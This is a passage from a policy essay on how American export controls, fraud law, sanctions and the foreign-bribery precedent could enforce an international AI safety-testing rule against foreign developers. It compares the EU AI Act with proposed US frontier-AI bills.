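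European companies such as Total left Iran in 2018 despite the EU's blocking statute, because access to American banks and customers was worth more to them than Iranian contracts. ASML would face a similar choice if the EU barred companies from complying with the MATCH Act, since obeying the EU might cost it the American parts it needs to build its machines.

### Whether retaliation has changed American enforcement

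Allied pressure has worked before. The 1982 pipeline controls lasted five months. The EU challenged the Helms-Burton Act at the World Trade Organization and settled with Washington in 1998. Successive presidents suspended the right to sue foreign companies under the act until President Trump allowed the lawsuits in 2019.

Chinese pressure has changed at least one American rule. BIS suspended the affiliates rule six weeks after issuing it, and the only big change in between was the fight over rare earths and tariffs. The evidence that Chinese pressure affected the Entity List is weaker. BIS added nobody to the list for more than a year after October 2025, which coincides with the truce, but the White House's public summary of the deal mentioned only the affiliates rule. Officials may have held back to protect the truce or for other reasons, such as Nvidia's hard lobbying against tougher enforcement.

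The blocking order may also have had some effect, although Trump had larger reasons to please the Chinese government. After visiting Beijing in May 2026, he said he was considering lifting the sanctions on the five refineries, according to media reports that Morrison Foerster cites.

Protests alone seem to have achieved little. China's commerce ministry attacked BIS's 31 May guidance on Chinese subsidiaries abroad. Lawyers told Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, that the guidance was more a clarification than a new restriction. BIS kept it and went further in November, a week after the two countries extended their truce.

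Criminal cases have been the least affected. Prosecutors charged Liaw and his colleagues in March, took Huawei to trial in September and indicted Shao in December, all during the truce. One official can suspend a rule by issuing a notice, but a president who wants to end a prosecution has to get the Justice Department to drop it, usually in front of a judge. That happened in the cases of Meng Wanzhou and Halkbank, but in both a foreign government had something that Washington badly wanted.

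The rare earth rule worked better than every other form of retaliation because it threatened factories in the United States and Europe within months. It may lose force with use. The United States and Europe are paying to open mines and magnet plants outside China, and American officials will have less reason to suspend rules once dysprosium is available elsewhere. But those plants will take years to build, and the two suspensions run out on 10 January 2027.

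## Whether these tools could support international AI rules

Most foreign complaints about American enforcement concern rules that Washington wrote and can suspend on its own. A safety rule that many governments agreed on might meet less resistance, but none exists yet. On 9 November 2026 six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and neither the United States nor China signed it. Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked governments to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks.

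Suppose countries adopt a treaty that requires developers to complete safety tests before any training run that will use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The United States joins, but Congress passes no new criminal law to implement it. A start-up in Jakarta then begins such a run on American chips without completing the tests.

### What American law could do about a skipped test

BIS has the strongest tool because it can attach conditions to an export licence. Breaking a condition violates the regulations, just as exporting without a licence does. Exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia since November 2026. BIS could approve a sale to a Jakarta data centre on condition that the operator requires proof of testing before any customer begins such a run. If the operator let the start-up go ahead without that proof, BIS could fine the operator and stop its supply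 of American chips. The 2018 export control act allows controls that help the United States "fulfill its declared international obligations", so a treaty would give this condition a firm legal basis.

BIS could look for such runs in the way it already does for Chinese customers, by setting a ceiling of 12,000,000 units of processing performance. Dividing by 16 bits gives 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At that speed the run would take years:

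10²⁶ ÷ (7.5 × 10¹⁷ per second) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 4.2 years

Training with 8-bit numbers would take about two years at theoretical peak speed, which no real cluster sustains for long. A developer who wants a finished model within a year therefore needs a site above the ceiling, or several unconnected ones.

The main gap is chips that left the United States before the treaty, without any such condition. BIS would need a new rule to cover them, and operators would object, as they can to the November rule, that the government was changing the terms after the sale. BIS also needs Indonesia's consent to inspect the site.

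If the start-up rents its chips from an American cloud company, fraud law may apply. Emailing a false test certificate to a company that would otherwise have refused the order looks like wire fraud, provided the courts accept computing time as property. Prosecutors could also use the general false statements statute, which carries up to five years in prison and can cover a lie to a private company if the lie relates to a matter within a federal agency's authority.

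Both charges require a lie, so if nobody asks about testing, the start-up can stay silent without committing fraud. The theory therefore works only if cloud companies have to ask. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks, but the proposal had not taken effect when the administration changed a year later. A 2024 bill in Congress would have put frontier models, advanced chips and cloud services under a single AI Safety Review Office.

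Sanctions could apply even if the case involved no lie and no American chips. Under IEEPA, the president has to declare that a foreign danger is an "unusual and extraordinary threat", and judges rarely question that declaration. Treasury could then block the start-up without showing that it had broken any law.

Trade secret law would not help enforce a safety-testing rule, because a developer who skips a test has not stolen anything. If the start-up had also stolen its training code, prosecutors could charge the theft, but they could do that even if it had tested the model carefully.

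### Chinese chips, renminbi and open weights

A developer in Shenzhen that also skips the tests could avoid nearly all of these tools by training its model on Huawei's Ascend processors in its own building, paying its suppliers in renminbi, and publishing the finished weights for anyone to download.

Such a run is already feasible. A cluster with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia B200s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 51 days at peak speed, and even low estimates of Huawei's 2026 chip output amount to several times that computing power.

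BIS has no licence to attach a condition to, but it does claim some authority over the chips themselves. In May 2025 it warned that Huawei's Ascend processors had probably been made in breach of the foreign direct product rule, so using them anywhere could violate American regulations. But that theory applies equally to a developer who tested its model thoroughly, and it would not cover a chip made without American tools. BIS also cannot inspect or fine anyone in Shenzhen who ignores it.

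Fraud law does not apply because the developer deceives no seller. If it uploaded the weights to an American site such as Hugging Face, they would cross American wires, but the developer would obtain no money or property from the upload. There are no dollar payments to trace, and the developer has stolen nothing.

Sanctions are the only remaining tool, and they are weaker here than in Jakarta. A company with no American property or customers has little for Treasury to freeze. IEEPA also forbids the president to restrict the import or export of "informational materials", which Congress defined broadly to protect publications, films and news. In 2020 federal judges blocked President Trump's restrictions on TikTok partly for that reason, and freely published model weights may well qualify for the same protection. So Treasury could punish the developer but might have no power to stop Americans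 from downloading its model.

Congress could close that gap with a specific law, as it did for TikTok in 2024 with a law the Supreme Court upheld in January 2025. But nobody could recall the copies already on thousands of computers. Treasury could also threaten the developer's banks and customers with secondary sanctions, but that would mean the kind of confrontation with large Chinese AI companies that the US government has so far avoided.

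### Laws that reach abroad by design

Legislators can avoid this patchwork by writing a safety law that covers foreigners from the start, as the European Union has done. Article 2 of its AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers foreign providers and users of AI systems if people use the output in the EU.

The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of the limit in the imaginary treaty. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw the model from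 the market.

Few governments could object in principle, because the Act depends on access to the EU's own market. But for the same reason, it does not cover everything that worries safety researchers. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, as well as military and national security uses. The Jakarta start-up could train a dangerous model and use it privately without breaking EU law. The Shenzhen developer could be covered even if it offers its model for free, because that can still count as placing it on the market, and the Act's relief for open models does not extend to those with systemic risk. It could exclude Europe from its licence terms, as the Chinese company Tencent has done with some of its models.

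Three proposals in the US Congress would also create a regulator for frontier developers within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them in early December.

| Law or bill | Whom it covers | Main duties | Penalties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models on the EU market, from any country | Evaluate models above 10²⁵ operations, reduce risks, report incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million; withdrawal from the market | In force; power to fine model providers since August 2026 |
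| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" | Publish risk reports; for large developers, safety frameworks and audits | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | Pending; revised version from November |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Get approval before release | Release blocked without approval | Introduced on 3 December |
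| SAFE AI Act | Frontier developers | Meet government standards; admit government evaluators before internal or external use | Release blocked; liability for harm to third parties | Discussion draft |

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). One of those cosponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

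The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) may reach less far than its wording suggests. It defines a frontier developer as an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained or begun to train a frontier model. That phrase is too weak to overcome the presumption against extraterritoriality, as prosecutors have found with the wire fraud statute. A court would probably apply the bill to a foreign company that sells Americans access to its model, and perhaps to one whose weights they can download, but probably not to the Jakarta start-up if all its customers were Indonesian. Congress could settle the matter in one sentence, as it did for trade secrets in 1996.

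The duties also depend on a company's size. The July bill required outside assessors only for companies with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Of the six Chinese companies that American agencies accuse of distillation, only Alibaba seems likely to come close to meeting both conditions. The bill would not have covered DeepSeek's V3, because its final training run would have taken only about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the bill's threshold, even if the chips had run at their theoretical top speed.

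One clause in the July bill would have limited enforcement abroad. It would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" for up to 90 days at a time, with a hearing and review by a court. No federal official could have restricted a frontier model on those grounds in any other way. Commerce could hardly have cited such a risk to send another letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June. A president who sanctioned a foreign developer over an imminent danger might have had to argue that the sanctions restricted the company, not the model.

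Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require approval before a model's release, so a foreign company would need permission to offer its model to Americans. This would work abroad much as EU law does.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the imaginary treaty, because it would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, make companies observe limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Its three sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Hashim considers it the strongest of the three proposals but thinks its biggest problem is that most measures would not start for 18 months. It would also be hard to enforce abroad, because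 American evaluators cannot work inside a company in Jakarta without Indonesia's permission.

### The foreign bribery precedent

Bribery is the best test of whether American prosecutions can help spread a rule. In 1977 the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) made the United States the first country to ban its companies from bribing foreign officials. For two decades prosecutions were rare, and American firms complained that their competitors could still pay bribes.

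In 1997 the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and five other states signed a convention that required each of them to make foreign bribery a crime. The FCPA already covered foreign companies with shares listed in the United States, and in 1998 Congress extended it to foreigners who further a bribe while on American territory. Prosecutions became common only after a series of international agreements, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *Influence Abroad* (2016). Many were against foreign companies. Of the ten companies with the largest settlements, only KBR was American, according to Washington Monthly's *The International Consequences of US Anti-Bribery Law* (2012). The others included Siemens, Daimler and Alcatel-Lucent.

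*The Long Arm of the Law* (Kaczmarek and Newman, 2011) examined whether these cases led other governments to bring their own. It found that, among the convention's original signatories between 1998 and 2008, a country was about twenty times more likely to begin enforcing its own foreign bribery law if American prosecutors had already acted against one of its companies. Germany and Britain, for example, began only after American authorities had pursued Daimler and British Aerospace.

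Kaczmarek and Newman suggested three reasons. An American case warns a country's companies that they risk punishment, helps local prosecutors get money and political support, and embarrasses a government that has done nothing.

Ten years later, Acorn and Allen's *Transnational Legal Spillover?* (2021) repeated the analysis with official OECD data up to 2018 and found a much smaller effect. Using the earlier method, an American case raised the odds of a first local case about 4.5 times. Acorn and Allen then counted later enforcement as well, because the convention is supposed to produce regular prosecutions. Hungary had brought more than two dozen actions, all from one investigation, while Finland had completed new cases in six different years. With later enforcement included, an American case made a first local case about 2.9 times as likely and had no reliable effect on later ones.

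Of the changes Acorn and Allen made, controlling for how much each country exports to corrupt places weakened the result most. German and British companies sell a great deal to countries where officials expect bribes, so American prosecutors and those at home are both likely to find cases against them. With this control, the effect of American prosecutions was no longer distinguishable from zero.

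That does not prove there was no effect. Only 18 countries in the data had a first case, so the estimates are imprecise. The final estimate for a first case is compatible with anything from a halving of the odds to an increase of about four and a half times. A modest one-time push is possible, but arguments about AI that use the twentyfold claim should also cite the later study.

France offers some evidence that American enforcement can push other countries to build up their own, an effect the statistics may miss. American authorities penalised Alcatel-Lucent, Total and Alstom, and resentment of this helped to produce a French law in 2016 that created an anti-corruption agency and let prosecutors settle with companies. French politicians openly wanted such fines to stop going to the US Treasury. In 2020 Airbus agreed to pay about €3.6 billion to France, Britain and the United States over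 bribery and export violations, and France received the largest share.

An AI rule would start from a worse position in some respects. The convention asked governments to extend a familiar crime, and officials in nearly every country already knew that taking bribes was wrong, but governments have no comparable shared idea of which tests an AI model must pass. Most countries also have no frontier developer to prosecute, so American cases could encourage enforcement in only a few places, chiefly China. Even after decades of practice and peer reviews, some countries still enforce the convention weakly. Eight original signatories had not completed any cases when Acorn and Allen wrote.

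### When Washington stopped

On 10 February 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to stop opening FCPA cases for 180 days while it reviewed its policy. He argued that overenforcement was hurting American companies abroad. New guidelines in June let prosecutors open cases again and set priorities that included bribery by drug cartels and bribery that had cost American companies business.

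An international rule that relied mainly on American prosecutors would have suddenly lost its main enforcer, without any country voting to change the rule. Export controls are no more stable, as the reversal over the H200 showed.

The pause also prompted other governments to act. In March 2025, British, French and Swiss prosecutors formed a task force against foreign bribery. They could do so because each country had its own law under the convention and did not depend on the American statute.

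### Objections and replies

Critics could reasonably expect Washington to use a safety rule selectively. It has already taken a share of H200 revenue, dropped the Halkbank case during diplomacy over Gaza, and exempted American-owned data centres from a licence requirement that their competitors face. Even at home, its policy is hard to predict. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, notes that a June 2026 executive order disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new AI models. Less than two weeks later, Commerce required a licence for access to Anthropic's new models.

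Selective enforcement is common and not always wrong, since no prosecutor can charge everyone. Self-interest doesn't necessarily make enforcement wrong either, because a rule can help both the state that enforces it and everyone else. The law professor Kevin Davis describes two explanations for the FCPA. One is moral, and the other is that bribes are an expensive way for American firms to win favours, so the United States gains by stopping them from paying. Rose-Ackerman and Hunt argue that a firm stance against bribery brings the United States long-term benefits even when its companies lose contracts.

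The harder question is whether American companies must obey the same rule. They now face state laws in places such as California and New York, but no binding federal safety standard. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, but that deadline implements a voluntary accord. If the Justice Department charged someone in Jakarta for skipping a test that a San Francisco lab could lawfully skip, other governments would not believe that safety was the reason.

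Another objection is that chip enforcement makes an agreement with China less likely. Beijing sees the controls as an attempt to hold China back, and would see a safety rule that relied on them the same way. Some American supporters of the controls do want both to hold China back and to make AI safer. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and like-minded officials fear that AI systems may soon be able to build their own successors. They argue that if this is dangerous enough to justify limiting the pace of AI development, the United States can slow down only if China does too, and that strict chip controls would ensure this.

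Chinese officials could object that a slowdown imposed by Washington does not bind Washington, and that China has every reason to end it as soon as it can make enough chips. Supporters can reply that pressure has not ruled out agreement before. In November 2024, two years after the first big round of chip controls, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But that was a statement of principle that required little of either side. An agreement on training runs would require inspections, which take far more trust.

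Enforcement may also push customers toward suppliers that American law cannot reach. China is already shifting to its own chips and to renminbi payments, and a similar shift may happen with AI models. The Office of Sen. Warner (2026) published a letter in August from five Democratic senators, who warned that inconsistent rules for American models would encourage businesses to switch to foreign ones, including Chinese ones. The senators wanted consistent rules, not fewer rules. The same reasoning applies abroad, since a foreign data centre can plan for a strict rule more easily than for a private letter.

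Using the chip controls for other purposes creates a particular problem for AI safety, because each use gives China more reason to free itself from them before governments have a safety rule to enforce. Supporters of early enforcement would answer that the US advantage is temporary anyway, so Washington should use it to win an agreement while it lasts, but this makes sense only if Washington does use it for that. Trading export licences for magnets or a share of Nvidia's revenue uses up the same advantage without making AI safer.

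### Chips in return for safety rules

Several proposals would make chip controls part of a bargain instead of a punishment. The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe modelled *Chips for Peace* (Lawfare, 2024) on President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, which offered countries civilian nuclear technology. Under his proposal, member states would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits with other countries, and working together to stop non-members from undercutting them, in part through export controls on chips.

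The Jakarta start-up would then be Indonesia's responsibility first, and the United States would not need to bring a fraud charge. If Indonesia had joined, it would have its own testing law and a reason to enforce it, because its chip supply would depend on keeping its commitments. If it had stayed out, the members could refuse to license the chips in the first place.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes a similar design. An international organisation would certify countries, not companies, by checking whether their regulators enforced the agreed standards. Members would then ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips to them. Governments would like this approach because it keeps foreign inspectors out of most laboratories, but one lax regulator could endanger everyone until the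 organisation noticed.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is an encouraging precedent. Its members restricted trade in those chemicals with non-members, except those that could show they were following the rules. Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified it. A few countries made most of the chemicals, just as a few now make advanced chips. But industry had substitutes for the chemicals, while a developer who gives up a large training run has no equally good alternative. The biggest producers also supported the treaty, whereas a chip agreement that excluded China would leave out the country with the strongest reason to build a rival supply.

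Most treaty drafts leave enforcement to member governments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft agreement in November 2025. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and put large stocks of chips under monitoring. An international body would help with verification, but each government would have to pass its own law and act against its own developers. The OECD convention also leaves enforcement to its members.

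That arrangement respects sovereignty and relies on existing national police and courts. It also shares the main weakness of the bribery convention, because a government may prefer not to prosecute its own national champion. American enforcement could serve as a backstop in those cases. It would work against a company in Jakarta, but sanctions would still be the only tool that could reach the Shenzhen developer, the company that matters most.

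### When other states might accept American enforcement

A dispute about shrimp illustrates what would make unilateral enforcement tolerable. In the 1990s the United States banned shrimp from countries that did not require fishing boats to use devices that let sea turtles escape from nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization. Its appeals body ruled in 1998 that a state could restrict imports to protect turtles, but that the United States had applied the ban unfairly. The United States had negotiated seriously with some countries and not others. It gave Caribbean and nearby countries three years to adapt, but gave the Asian ones about four months. Governments whose applications failed received no hearing or written reasons.

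The United States kept the ban but began accepting other methods that protected turtles equally well, and it offered talks to the Asian countries. Malaysia challenged the ban again and lost in 2001 because the procedure had become fairer, even though the U.S. connection to the turtles had not changed.

The same conditions would apply to an AI rule. First, the states concerned should have agreed on its content, or at least had a fair chance to negotiate it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus, despite recent political shifts, that developers should write and publish plans for managing the risks of frontier models. This is a modest basis for agreement, since a requirement to publish a plan is easier to accept than a requirement to pass a test.

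If the rules applied equally, laboratories in San Francisco and Shenzhen would have to meet the same test. The OECD convention has a useful clause saying that "national economic interest" must not influence investigations and prosecutions. A similar clause for AI would rule out much of what the United States has done with chip controls. Enforcement against an American company would be the most persuasive evidence that the clause was having an effect.

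Notice is the easiest condition to meet. Companies need published thresholds, time to comply and written reasons for a refusal. The November data centre rule provides some of this, but the June letter to Anthropic provided almost none. Notice also matters in American courts, because a foreign developer who had never heard of a testing rule would have a strong due process defence, and skipping a test is much less obviously criminal than faking a server.

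Finally, the United States could defer to a home state that enforces the rules itself. Under the OECD convention, governments with overlapping jurisdiction are supposed to consult on which of them should prosecute. In the Airbus case, the Justice Department acknowledged that France and Britain had a much stronger claim to jurisdiction over the bribery than it did, and French prosecutors led the settlement. For AI, a state could earn that deference by having a qualified regulator, real penalties and a record of using them. The United States would step in only when the home state could not or would not act.

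If Washington alone judges whether the home state qualifies, its own interests will again influence the outcome. An international body would be more credible, but it could rule against the United States. American prosecutors would then have to share enough evidence for a Chinese regulator to deal with a case properly, and drop their own case once it had. They have managed this with France, an ally whose courts they trust, but not with Singapore in the Megaspeed inquiry.
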